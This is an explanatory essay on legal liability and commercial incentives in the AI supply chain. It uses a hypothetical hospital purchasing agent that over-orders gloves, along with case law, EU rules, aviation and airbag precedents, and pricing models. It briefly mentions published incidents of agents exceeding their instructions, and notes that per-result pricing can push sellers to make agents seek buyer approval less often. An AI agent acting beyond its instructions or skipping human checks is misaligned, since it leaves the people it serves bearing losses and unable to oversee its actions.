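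Customers promise more in return. AWS customers must cover third-party claims about their use of the service and about any dispute between them and their own users. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to cover claims related to the applications they built, whether or not they had broken a rule. Anthropic's customers must cover only claims about their breaches of the usage policy and certain other terms, and claims related to the data they send. Even this narrower promise might cover claims over the glove order, because the hospital's stock figure, with its misleading unit, was data that the firm sent to the model.

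All three companies exempt these indemnities from the cap. The cap is mutual, but the exemptions favor the supplier. The customer promises to cover, without limit, many of the claims that people harmed by its agent might bring against the supplier, while the supplier's own unlimited promise concerns intellectual property. Still, an indemnity from a small firm may be worth no more than the firm can pay.

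Lawyers who advise buyers have warned about this. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists incorrect orders among the likely harms and notes that standard indemnities typically don't cover what an agent does. The published terms support these warnings, though law firms have an interest in making contracts sound risky.

### One bad order, company by company

The glove order, for 2,000 boxes at $24,000 instead of 20 at $240, can show what this means in money.

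The hospital might first try to get out of the purchase. A model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions. Reed and colleagues note an exception for cases where the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. After years of orders for 20 boxes, a manufacturer should probably have noticed one for 2,000. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it, but many legal systems have a comparable rule for obvious mistakes.

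Suppose the argument fails, perhaps because the manufacturer's software accepted the order automatically. The hospital sells the 1,980 surplus boxes, which cost $23,760, for $3,760, losing $20,000. The order has also used up the month's budget, so the agent stops buying. The hospital runs short of infusion sets and postpones operations, losing another $30,000 in income and bringing the total loss to $50,000.

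The hospital pays the small firm $12,000 a year for the agent. If their contract follows the usual pattern, the firm would owe at most a year's fees, and nothing for lost income. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* says caps of about that size are common in IT contracts, but that a cap matters only if the supplier has broken the contract, which is hard to show. English law implies a duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and a firm can meet it by developing the agent carefully, even if the agent makes mistakes. The customer must also prove that the firm's failing caused the mistake, which can be hard because an AI system may not behave the same way twice.

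The firm has another defence, because contracts of this kind typically require the customer to keep its data accurate and the hospital changed the unit without telling anyone. If nobody broke a contract, the hospital bears the whole $50,000.

The hospital recovers more if the firm promised to install a limit on order size and never did. The $30,000 of lost income is still excluded, and the cap reduces the other $20,000 to $12,000. The firm may then try to recover the $12,000 from the model provider, which it paid $9,000 over the past year for all its customers' agents. It will probably get nothing, because the provider promised nothing about quantities. If the firm could show that the provider caused the loss by breaking some other promise, it could recover at most $9,000, and the provider would argue that the firm's payment to the hospital was an indirect loss. The cloud company owes nothing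 because its servers worked normally.

| Outcome | Hospital bears | Small firm bears | Model provider bears | Cloud company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody broke a contract | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The firm broke its promise to limit orders | $38,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The firm and the model provider each broke a promise | $38,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 | $0 |

The model provider could probably pay the whole loss easily, but it bears at most 18 per cent because its liability cap depends on what its customer paid. If the agent had made the same mistake at ten hospitals, the firm could owe up to $120,000, and the provider's maximum would still be $9,000.

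Some of this is negotiable. Clifford Chance thinks customers who pay substantial sums may win higher caps and broader indemnities, but those who buy off-the-shelf tools may not. Bristows suggests writing the agent's expected behaviour into the contract. A hospital could, for example, ask for a promise that no order above three times the usual price will go through without a buyer's approval. A breach would be easy to prove, because the hospital would not have to show how the model reached its decision.

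The standard terms may also become harder to enforce as agents become more independent. Many suppliers tell customers not to rely on outputs without human review. That condition suits a program that drafts orders for someone to approve better than one sold as needing no approval. Bristows notes that English courts are reluctant to interpret a contract in a way that reduces a party's central obligation to a "mere declaration of intent". It's unclear how the courts would treat a supplier that sold an autonomous agent and then blamed the customer for letting it act on its own.

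### When the injured person signed nothing

Suppose the shortage of infusion sets delays a patient's treatment and she is seriously hurt. She has no contract with the firm, the model provider or the cloud company, so their caps and disclaimers don't bind her. In England, a business can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, even against its own customer.

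Someone harmed by a hospital's AI agent would probably sue the hospital first. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

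Reed and colleagues explain that a deployer's responsibility generally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the deployer took. Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability is not a good defence. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, anyone who deploys one should expect that it may behave unpredictably.

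Companies further up the chain can also face claims directly. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent. The applicant could sue Workday regardless of what it and the employers had agreed about liability.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was more at fault. The law therefore doesn't make suppliers liable for every agent built on their models, but they have to defend their own conduct.

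Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. The suit concerns OpenAI's conduct as a developer, so a win for the state would not necessarily make OpenAI responsible for what customers build. But it could establish that a developer owes the public a minimum level of care that no customer contract can waive.

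### The American rule for component makers

In the United States, an injured person can usually sue the maker of a defective product without having bought anything from it. The question for AI suppliers is when that person can also sue a company that made only a part. The standard answer is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It has no legal force until a court adopts it, but many courts have followed its approach.

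Under section 5, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

The reasoning behind the rule is that a supplier of sound parts shouldn't have to inspect products it had no role in designing. Otherwise, every maker of screws, switches or engines would have to become an expert in its customers' businesses. In 2004 the Texas Supreme Court applied this reasoning in a case where a truck driver was hurt in a rollover. It refused to make the seat's manufacturer share the cost, because the seat itself was not defective and the manufacturer had no part in designing the truck around it.

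The patient could first argue that the model itself was defective. A model that accepts absurd quantities might be defective if the provider could reasonably have designed it otherwise. But the provider would reply that no general-purpose model can determine how many gloves a hospital uses, and that the small firm should have added a limit. On that view, the fault was in the firm's design, so the provider would be liable only if it had taken a substantial part in that design.

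American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide proceed with product liability claims over Character.AI, a chatbot app. She had also sued Google, alleging that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and the judge let the claim against Google as a component maker proceed too. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the theory never reached a jury. But the ruling shows that a model supplier can't count on getting such a claim dismissed at the outset.

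None of this would help the hospital recover its $50,000, because American product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property and leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

### Why checking a customer's design can increase liability

The component rule gives model providers a reason not to vet agents. A provider that knows nothing about the purchasing agent has clearly not participated in its design, but if it studies the agent, asks for changes and approves the result, the patient's lawyers can argue that it has.

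According to the commentary to section 5, a supplier's involvement is not substantial merely because it gives technical advice about a component or builds one to the customer's specification. Collins, which wrote the 737 MAX's flight-control software to Boeing's requirements, could have relied on the second point. Helping to redesign the finished product so that the component will fit is more likely to count. A model provider's support staff could therefore answer the small firm's questions with little risk to the provider, but the risk would be much greater if its engineers helped to write the agent's instructions and decide which orders needed approval.

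A yes-or-no review, like the one OpenAI ran until 2022, probably does not count as participating in the design. But it could create liability under a different rule. Someone who undertakes to check a product to protect others may have to do so carefully, particularly if people rely on the check. If the hospital bought the agent because the model provider had approved it, and the reviewer had overlooked the missing order limit, the patient could argue that the review was negligent.

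This can give providers a reason not to review agents, even when review would prevent harm. Suppose 1,000 agents run on a provider's model and ten of them would each cause $1 million of injuries. Without any review, people suffer $10 million of harm and the provider may owe nothing, because it had no part in the designs. If the provider reviews all 1,000 and catches nine of the ten, the harm falls to $1 million, but the provider is worse off because it has paid for the reviews and may have to share the cost of the injuries caused by the agent it missed.

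Providers still have some reasons to check. A provider that ignores obvious danger signs may face a negligence claim anyway, and a review can protect its reputation and its customers. A court might also find the model itself defective because it had a known tendency to accept absurd orders, and then staying out of the agent's design would not protect the provider. The rule doesn't forbid involvement, and a provider confident in its reviewers may decide that the added liability risk is small.

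The liability rule favours general instructions over individual checks. The provider would give every firm whose agents spend money the assumption of use described for the purchasing agent, which requires a price check that doesn't use the model. This would warn firms about the provider's own component without designing anyone's product. Telling one firm that its price check was good enough would bring the provider closer to designing that firm's product. The provider is therefore legally safer if it instructs every firm but doesn't check whether they comply.

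Lawmakers could protect a provider from liability when it reviews a customer's agent in good faith. The protection would have to be narrow, because otherwise a provider that had largely dictated an agent's design could call its work a review and avoid responsibility.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States in settling whether software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems and cloud-based software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Member states must turn the new directive into national law, so some details will vary.

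Liability doesn't depend on carelessness. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. She can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of any defective component that made it defective. Components include software and digital services that a product needs to work. A hosted model in a purchasing agent appears to qualify, though no court has yet decided this.

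If both the small firm and the model provider are liable, each is liable for the full amount. If the firm had no money, the patient could collect everything from the model provider, which would then have to try to recover the firm's share. This shifts the risk that the firm goes bankrupt from the patient to the provider. A contract can't limit the patient's claim, but the companies may divide the cost between themselves as far as national law allows, so the provider could enforce an indemnity against the firm after paying.

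The provider has a defence that resembles the American rule. A component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The model provider would again point to the missing order limit. But the directive has no provision making a supplier of a sound component liable for taking part in the product's design, so reviewing a customer's agent adds less risk than in the United States. A careless review could still lead to a negligence claim under national law. In 2025 the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal to make fault-based claims over AI easier.

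Several of the directive's other rules matter especially for AI:

- Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, they presume that the product was defective.
- A court can presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. This helps with the difficulty Bristows describes, that an AI system may not repeat its mistake.
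- Courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, as Blycha and colleagues point out.
- A manufacturer that keeps control through updates remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

The rule on updates ties liability to the control that a hosted provider keeps over its model. Because the provider can change the model overnight, it can't claim to have no influence over a hospital's copy, as a company that sold software on a disc once could. Leaving an old version running with a known dangerous flaw might itself count against the provider.

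Only people can claim under the directive, not organisations, and it doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Any claim by the hospital over its surplus gloves therefore still depends on its contract with the firm. The directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company puts such software into a commercial product, the patient would sue that company. If the agent used an open-weight model published on those terms, the small firm could therefore be the only manufacturer with any liability.

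### Article 25 and the right to rule out high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties that apply before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't cover compensation. Screening job applicants is one of its high-risk uses, while ordering gloves isn't. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance staff to turn those duties into practical questions. A company that builds another firm's general-purpose model into a high-risk product is responsible for complying with the high-risk rules, which include documenting the system, managing its risks and making sure that people can oversee it. To do so, it needs information that only the model's developer has.

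Article 25 determines who carries these duties when several companies are involved. If a firm markets a general-purpose AI assistant as a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. The original provider must still give the firm information and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

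That exception is reasonable up to a point, because a company that never wanted its assistant to judge job applicants shouldn't have to help someone use it that way. But a supplier can qualify for the exception just by writing a prohibition, even if it never enforces it. A firm that ignores the prohibition loses its right to the supplier's help, and its customers end up with a high-risk tool that its maker knows less about.

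The exception doesn't remove every duty to share information. Article 25 separately requires a company that supplies components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to firms that build on those models. Punzi and colleagues still expect gaps in the information those firms receive, especially when the model is proprietary.

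The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 25 follows the high-risk timetable. Until then, a firm that wants more information about a model for a high-risk product has to rely mainly on Article 53 and on what it can negotiate.

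OpenAI states in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must check its information and use their own judgement about patients. These positions are compatible because hospitals can use the product for research and paperwork, but a doctor who consults it about a patient may not notice when that use becomes diagnosis or treatment. Under the AI Act, a product's intended purpose depends on its maker's advertising and sales material as well as its terms, so a clause can't exclude a use that the company's sales staff promote.

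A prohibition protects a supplier even less under the Product Liability Directive, because courts assess safety in light of reasonably foreseeable use, and a supplier may know that many customers will try a use it has forbidden. A firm that ignores the prohibition may also be unable to get the information it needs to meet the AI Act's requirements, partly because the supplier can lawfully decline to help. If the firm's product then fails those requirements, it could start a liability case at a disadvantage, since a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury in question.

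## How liability and payment change what suppliers do

Writing a prohibition costs a supplier almost nothing, but enforcing it means losing paying customers. A supplier has little financial reason to enforce it unless it expects to bear some of the harm those customers cause. Simple arithmetic shows how large a share of the harm it would have to bear, and how much good refusing a customer would do.

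### When it pays to refuse a customer

Suppose the small software firm has grown, and the model provider now earns a margin of $50,000 a year from it. Call this margin m. Let p be the chance that the firm's agent causes serious harm within a year, H the cost of that harm, and s the share of the cost that the provider would bear through lawsuits and settlements. A provider that cared only about money would refuse the firm when

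s × p × H > m

If a shortage of supplies could injure several patients, causing harm (H) of $20 million, and its annual probability (p) is 1 per cent, the expected harm is $200,000 a year. The provider's decision then depends on what share of that amount it would bear.

| Share the provider bears (s) | Expected cost to the provider | Margin it would give up | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $20,000 | $50,000 | Supply |
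| 0.5 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Refuse |
| 1 | $200,000 | $50,000 | Refuse |

The provider's decision changes when its share of the losses exceeds a quarter. Standard contracts keep its share of a hospital's losses close to zero, and the American rule on component makers may do the same for losses from patients' injuries.

Refusing prevents only part of the $200,000 of expected harm, because the firm may find an equivalent model elsewhere. If r is the chance that it does, refusing prevents p × H × (1 − r), which is $20,000 when r is 0.9. A provider that bears half the harm would save $100,000 by refusing, but expected harm to patients would fall by only $20,000, and the other $180,000 would move to a competitor's model. Making one provider more liable raises s, which makes it more willing to refuse but doesn't change how much harm its refusal prevents.

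Liability that applies to every provider can also lower r. If competitors bear the same share and earn similar margins, they will refuse the firm too, leaving it with only open-weight models and any foreign providers that the law can't reach. If that cut r to 0.3, a refusal would prevent $140,000 of expected harm.

The provider could also supply the model only on condition that the firm adds a price check that doesn't use the model. If the check cut p to 0.1 per cent, expected harm would fall to $20,000, and a provider that bears half of it would expect to pay $10,000 and keep $40,000 of its margin. If the firm accepted the check, patients would be $180,000 better off, nine times the gain from a refusal with r at 0.9. A provider that bears a substantial share of the harm therefore has a good reason to insist on the check before it considers refusing.

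This analysis is weak because the provider seldom knows p, and may know only its average across customers. If one customer in 100 ran an agent with a 1 per cent chance of serious harm and the rest were harmless, the average expected harm would be $2,000 per customer. Even a provider that bore all of that harm would still supply everyone, including the dangerous customer. If more than a quarter of the customers were dangerous, the average would exceed $50,000, and a provider that couldn't tell them apart would do better to drop them all.

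### Refusing customers who are worth serving

Full liability can also stop an agent that does more good than harm. Suppose the agent produces a total benefit of $300,000 a year, including the provider's $50,000 margin and the time and money that the firm and its hospitals save. If the expected harm is $200,000 a year, the agent has an expected net benefit of $100,000. But a provider that bears all the harm would expect to lose $150,000 a year, so it refuses to supply the agent.

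The provider could raise its price instead. If it charged the firm another $150,000, it would break even, and the firm and hospitals would still be $100,000 ahead. This works only if the provider can estimate each customer's risk and the customer can pay in advance. A provider that sells to anyone with a payment card at a published price can't estimate each customer's risk or collect the extra payment in advance.

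Lowering the provider's share to 0.2 would fix this case, because the provider would expect to pay $40,000 and would supply the firm. But the provider would also supply an equally dangerous agent with a total benefit of only $100,000, which does more harm than good. No single share leads to the right decision for both agents, because the provider decides based on its margin, not the total benefit.

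In the early 1990s DuPont and several other makers of plastics and silicones stopped or restricted sales to companies that made medical implants. Patients hurt by a jaw implant containing DuPont's Teflon had sued DuPont as well as the implant's maker. When Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998, it found that courts had very rarely held such suppliers liable, but that defending the cases cost far more than the suppliers could earn from implant firms. In the refusal model, s was small, but the legal cost of proving that was larger than m. The suppliers had no practical way to tell good implants from bad ones, so they withdrew from the whole implant business. The 1998 law lets most materials suppliers get out of such lawsuits early. A model provider facing similar legal costs could withdraw from medicine by adding one line to its usage policy.

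Makers of small aircraft also withdrew. Annual American sales of general aviation aircraft, meaning civil aircraft other than airliners, fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech, two of the largest makers, left the business over liability. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that makers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. Pilots kept flying old aircraft, and Nelson and Drews attribute a 25 to 35 per cent rise in the accident rate between 1981 and 2000 to the ageing fleet. Some people also built their own aircraft, which crash more often. Liability was probably not the only cause, since the early 1980s also brought a recession and high interest rates. But even if it caused only half of the decline in sales, it kept many pilots in older aircraft.

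The refusal model assumed that a refused customer finds an equivalent product. Suppose instead that the firm moves to an open-weight model without the provider's filters, and its chance of causing serious harm rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent. With r at 0.9, expected harm after the refusal is 0.9 × 1.5% × $20 million, or $270,000, compared with $200,000 before. At that value of r, a refusal increases expected harm whenever the substitute is at least an eighth more dangerous than the original.

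### Small aircraft after 1994

Congress responded to the decline with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended makers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the law, although it took away their members' right to sue, because they worried about makers leaving the market. Cessna and Beech soon began producing small aircraft again.

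The economists Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law's 18-year limit as a natural experiment to estimate how liability affects the people who use a product. A change in liability normally alters the behaviour of both makers and users. Here the makers had designed the aircraft decades earlier and could do little to change them, so almost any change in accidents had to come from owners and pilots.

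In a 2008 version of the paper, Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the FAA's registry for 1982 to 2003, with 367,176 yearly observations. Because accidents are rare, they chose half the sample from aircraft that had had at least one, then weighted the results to match the whole fleet. They compared aircraft whose makers were still liable with those whose makers were not, allowing for age, model and year. Ending the maker's liability reduced accidents by about 11 per cent, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 a year per 1,000 aircraft. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's post on Marginal Revolution, a blog he co-writes, gives the published estimate as 13.6 per cent.

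Two checks support the result. Aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed showed nearly the same fall as those already older in 1994. When Helland and Tabarrok pretended the law dated from 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Owners who could no longer sue retired some aircraft sooner and flew less at night. They also seem to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans more often, though the evidence comes only from aircraft that crashed. Helland and Tabarrok found fewer minor accidents but no fall in serious ones, which pilots already had a strong reason to avoid, whoever paid afterwards.

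The 2008 version explains the result with a model in which the maker bears a share of each loss and the user bears the rest. Each spends on safety only as long as another dollar reduces their own losses by at least a dollar. If a model provider and a hospital each bore half of a loss, each would stop spending once another dollar prevented less than $2 of harm. If the provider bore a tenth, it would stop once another dollar prevented less than $10 of harm, and the hospital would stop at about $1.11. Since the shares add up to one, no division of the loss gives both parties a full reason to be careful.

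A negligence rule can avoid this problem by giving both parties a reason to be careful. A provider that takes reasonable care pays nothing, and the hospital bears the remaining loss. The rule depends on courts being able to define reasonable care, which they have hardly begun to do for AI models.

The aircraft study doesn't show that supplier liability is a mistake for AI agents. It measured only how users responded, not how much safer manufacturers made new aircraft because they feared lawsuits. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have plenty of safety information, which may not be true of other products. A pilot is also both at risk and in control. A patient waiting for an infusion set has no such control, so a right to sue the model provider can't make her careless. The hospital might become careless if it expected the provider to pay its bills.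 The results are therefore a better argument against letting hospitals recover everything from a provider than against letting patients do so.

### When the supplier's own part is at fault

In these examples the customer chose the dangerous use. When the part itself is dangerous, the supplier's share of the harm should be large, and the supplier has to decide whether to admit the fault. Admitting it is sure to cost money now, while keeping quiet will cost more later, but only if somebody finds out. Convair's managers faced a similar choice over the DC-10's cargo door.

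The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill an airbag with gas. Some burst and threw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty in a US court to wire fraud because it had given carmakers false test data about its inflators for years. It agreed to pay $1 billion, most of it to the carmakers, and filed for bankruptcy a few months later.

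The threat of liability did not make Takata honest, perhaps partly because the harm came slowly. The propellant in its airbag inflators degrades after long exposure to humidity and temperature changes, so an inflator that works when new can become dangerous years later. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose, so once expected claims exceed everything it owns, further injuries cost its owners nothing more.

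Nine years after Takata's bankruptcy, the carmakers that integrated its airbags are still recalling vehicles. In November 2026 Toyota recalled more than 300,000 vehicles with Takata airbags, according to Scripps News' *Toyota recalls more than 300,000 vehicles over potentially deadly airbag defect* (2026). ABC News' *Honda recalling more than 810,000 vehicles due to airbag inflator issue* (2026) reports that Honda recalled another 810,592 three days later. Honda's dealers replace the inflators free of charge.

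Takata's customers relied on Takata's own tests. Firms that build on a foundation model often similarly rely on the provider's published safety results. They can repeat at least some of those tests at low cost, whereas a carmaker has to destroy an inflator to test it.

ARC Automotive, an American company, makes inflators for companies that build airbag modules, which carmakers then install. On 27 April 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked ARC to declare a defect in 67 million inflators made over 18 years. NHTSA suspected that debris from welding could block the opening through which the gas escapes. ARC has not admitted any defect, and there may not be one.

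ARC Automotive (2023) refused two weeks later. It said that there had been only seven ruptures in the United States, that investigators had ruled out welding debris in two of them, and that Delphi had made about 11 million of the inflators. It argued that a few isolated failures are inevitable in mass production and don't amount to a defect. It added that it had fired 918 inflators recovered from salvage yards, in a test programme agreed with NHTSA and the carmakers, and that none had ruptured.

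ARC wrote that the tests showed 99 per cent reliability with 99 per cent confidence. The arithmetic is correct. The programme fired 459 inflators of each of two designs, and if one in 100 were faulty, the chance of 459 firings without a rupture would be about 1 per cent. But one in 100 would be a catastrophic failure rate for an airbag, and if one inflator in 10,000 were faulty, all 918 firings would still succeed about 91 per cent of the time. The programme also concentrated on inflators made around the same dates as two that had ruptured, in 2002 and 2003, so it showed little about the rest of the 18 years.

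ARC's legal argument was stronger. ARC argued that NHTSA can make carmakers recall vehicles but can't make a parts supplier recall parts already fitted to them. If so, agreeing to a recall would only have meant publicly admitting that its inflators were defective, which people suing ARC could have used. But after three ruptures in one of its models, General Motors told ARC that it would recall about 994,000 vehicles as a precaution.

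NHTSA confirmed its initial finding of a defect in August 2024 but backed away from seeking a recall that December. ABC News' *US retreats from seeking recall of nearly 50 million air bag inflators* reports that the agency decided to investigate further after carmakers pointed to differences between the inflators in their vehicles and between the plants that made them. According to the article, the inflators are in about 49 million vehicles and have caused at least seven injuries and two deaths in the United States and Canada since 2009.

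By 29 April 2026, almost 11 years after opening its investigation, NHTSA had still not ordered a recall of ARC's inflators. That day it ordered a recall of inflators from a Chinese company, DTN, a step that the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026) describes as rare. According to NHTSA (2026), DTN had replied that the inflators might be counterfeit. Liability has little effect on a supplier that can plausibly deny having made the part.

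If a provider's model misread a unit once in a million orders, the provider could argue, as ARC did, that each case was an isolated error, and outsiders could not easily show a pattern. But the evidence would be much cheaper to collect than in ARC's case. A regulator could run the same model on ten million simulated orders without destroying anything, provided the provider kept that version available.

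### Paying for repairs or for flying hours

Payment terms affect a supplier every month, while liability affects it only after something goes wrong and someone makes a claim. Under a time-and-materials contract, an airline pays an engine maker for parts and labour whenever an engine needs repair. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays a fee for every hour the aircraft flies, and the engine maker covers the repairs. Rolls-Royce, which pioneered this kind of contract, calls it Power by the Hour.

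An engine maker paid for repairs earns more when its engines fail more often. If it is paid by the hour instead, it has to pay for the repairs itself, so it ought to make more reliable engines. But under an hourly contract the airline no longer pays for breakdowns, so it may treat the engines less gently. Reputation might outweigh both effects. When a Rolls-Royce engine blew apart on a Qantas flight in 2010, the shares of both companies fell by roughly 10 per cent.

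*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2011; published in *Management Science* in 2012) tested this with Rolls-Royce's own records. The data covered 763 engines removed for maintenance between July 2002 and July 2007. The main analysis used the 305 engines, belonging to 48 customers, that had at least one unplanned removal. The study measured reliability as the average flying hours between unplanned removals.

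After a statistical correction, reliability was 25 to 40 per cent higher under the hourly contracts. Rolls-Royce also brought those engines in for planned maintenance more often, about every 6,300 flying hours compared with 8,000 under the repair contracts, which may explain part of the improvement. Guajardo and colleagues think more careful work at each visit explains some of the rest.

The result depends heavily on the correction. The plain averages differed by only about 10 per cent, and a simple regression that controlled for the engines' age, use and owners showed almost no effect. Guajardo and colleagues argue that these comparisons are misleading because airlines choose their contracts. An airline that expects to work its engines hard has more reason to buy the insurance, so the hourly contracts attract engines that would have failed more often anyway. The correction estimates this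 hidden difference from which contracts the airlines chose. It assumes that the unobserved factors follow a particular statistical distribution. There was no outside event, such as a change in the law, that assigned contracts to airlines at random.

The correction is plausible, and the results held up when Guajardo and colleagues changed several of their assumptions. But the evidence is weaker than that from the aircraft law, where an age limit decided which owners lost the right to sue. The study also measured unplanned removals, which are expensive and disruptive but seldom dangerous, so it supports the claim that payment affects everyday reliability but can't show whether payment affects rare disasters.

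### How AI suppliers charge

Model providers mostly charge by volume, regardless of how good the answers are. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes two kinds of fee. The fee for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's data to suit that customer's needs, usually depends on how much data the customer supplies. The fee for using the model depends on how much text goes in and out.

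Charging by volume resembles the repair contract, because the provider earns more when an agent has to do a job twice. Suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a month, and each attempt brings the provider 5 cents and costs it 2 cents. If every order goes through the first time, the provider makes $30. If 100 orders need a second attempt, it makes $33. If the firm instead pays 5.5 cents per completed order, however many attempts it takes, the provider makes $33 with the repeated attempts and $35 without them, so fixing the problem raises its profit.

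| What the customer pays for | Provider's income when an order needs a second attempt | Closest aircraft contract |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of text | Rises | Repairs |
| A flat monthly subscription | Stays the same, while its costs rise | Flying hours, loosely |
| Each completed order | Stays the same, while its costs rise | Flying hours |
| Each completed order, with a refund if it is wrong | Stays the same, or falls if the order is wrong | Flying hours, with a penalty |

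The comparison with repairs is a little unfair to model providers, because most of their income comes from steps that work, whereas an engine maker on a repair contract is paid because something broke. The small firm can also switch to a model that needs fewer attempts, and the risk of losing it probably matters more to the provider than a few dollars of extra usage. Volume pricing has a larger effect on refusals, because the most active agents bring in the most money. They have the largest m in the refusal model, so a provider is most reluctant to lose them as customers.

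Under a flat subscription, the provider earns nothing extra when the agent repeats work, but it has a reason to make the agent do less. The agent could then waste fewer steps or run fewer checks, and the customer may not be able to tell which.

Some companies that sell finished agents charge for results. Intercom, for example, has charged for each customer query that its service agent resolves, and has counted a query as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. The definition matters because a customer who gives up in frustration may look the same as a satisfied one. Airlines and engine makers don't have this problem because both can count flying hours. A company that charges for results but pays for its model by volume bears the cost of the model's mistakes and passes none of it up to the model provider.

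Payment for completed orders also gives the seller a reason to make the agent check with buyers less often, because the seller earns nothing while the agent waits for a buyer to confirm an unusual quantity. The firm and the hospital could agree to count a justified question as a completed job, but they would then have to agree on which questions were justified.

Under any of these terms, the order for 2,000 boxes of gloves would have counted as a success because it went through on the first attempt. A refund would have returned only 5.5 cents, while the surplus gloves cost the hospital $20,000. To make the loss matter to the provider, the contract would need a warranty that pays up to $20,000 when an oversized order goes through without a buyer's approval. A provider with that warranty in its contract would want to know whether the firm had installed the price check.

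## Who has the authority to set the limits

A provider that made the price check a condition of supply would partly decide how a hospital buys its gloves. Few people would object, because the check is a small burden and the hospital can buy a different agent. It is less obvious that a company should decide what a government may do with its product. Two American courts considered that question in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes.

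### The two restrictions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's terms were looser than Anthropic's ordinary usage policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

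Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude Gov to do and had no technical way to enforce them. The Department seemed content with this for a time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Department move to another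 supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while compelling Anthropic to supply it implied that the government could not do without it.

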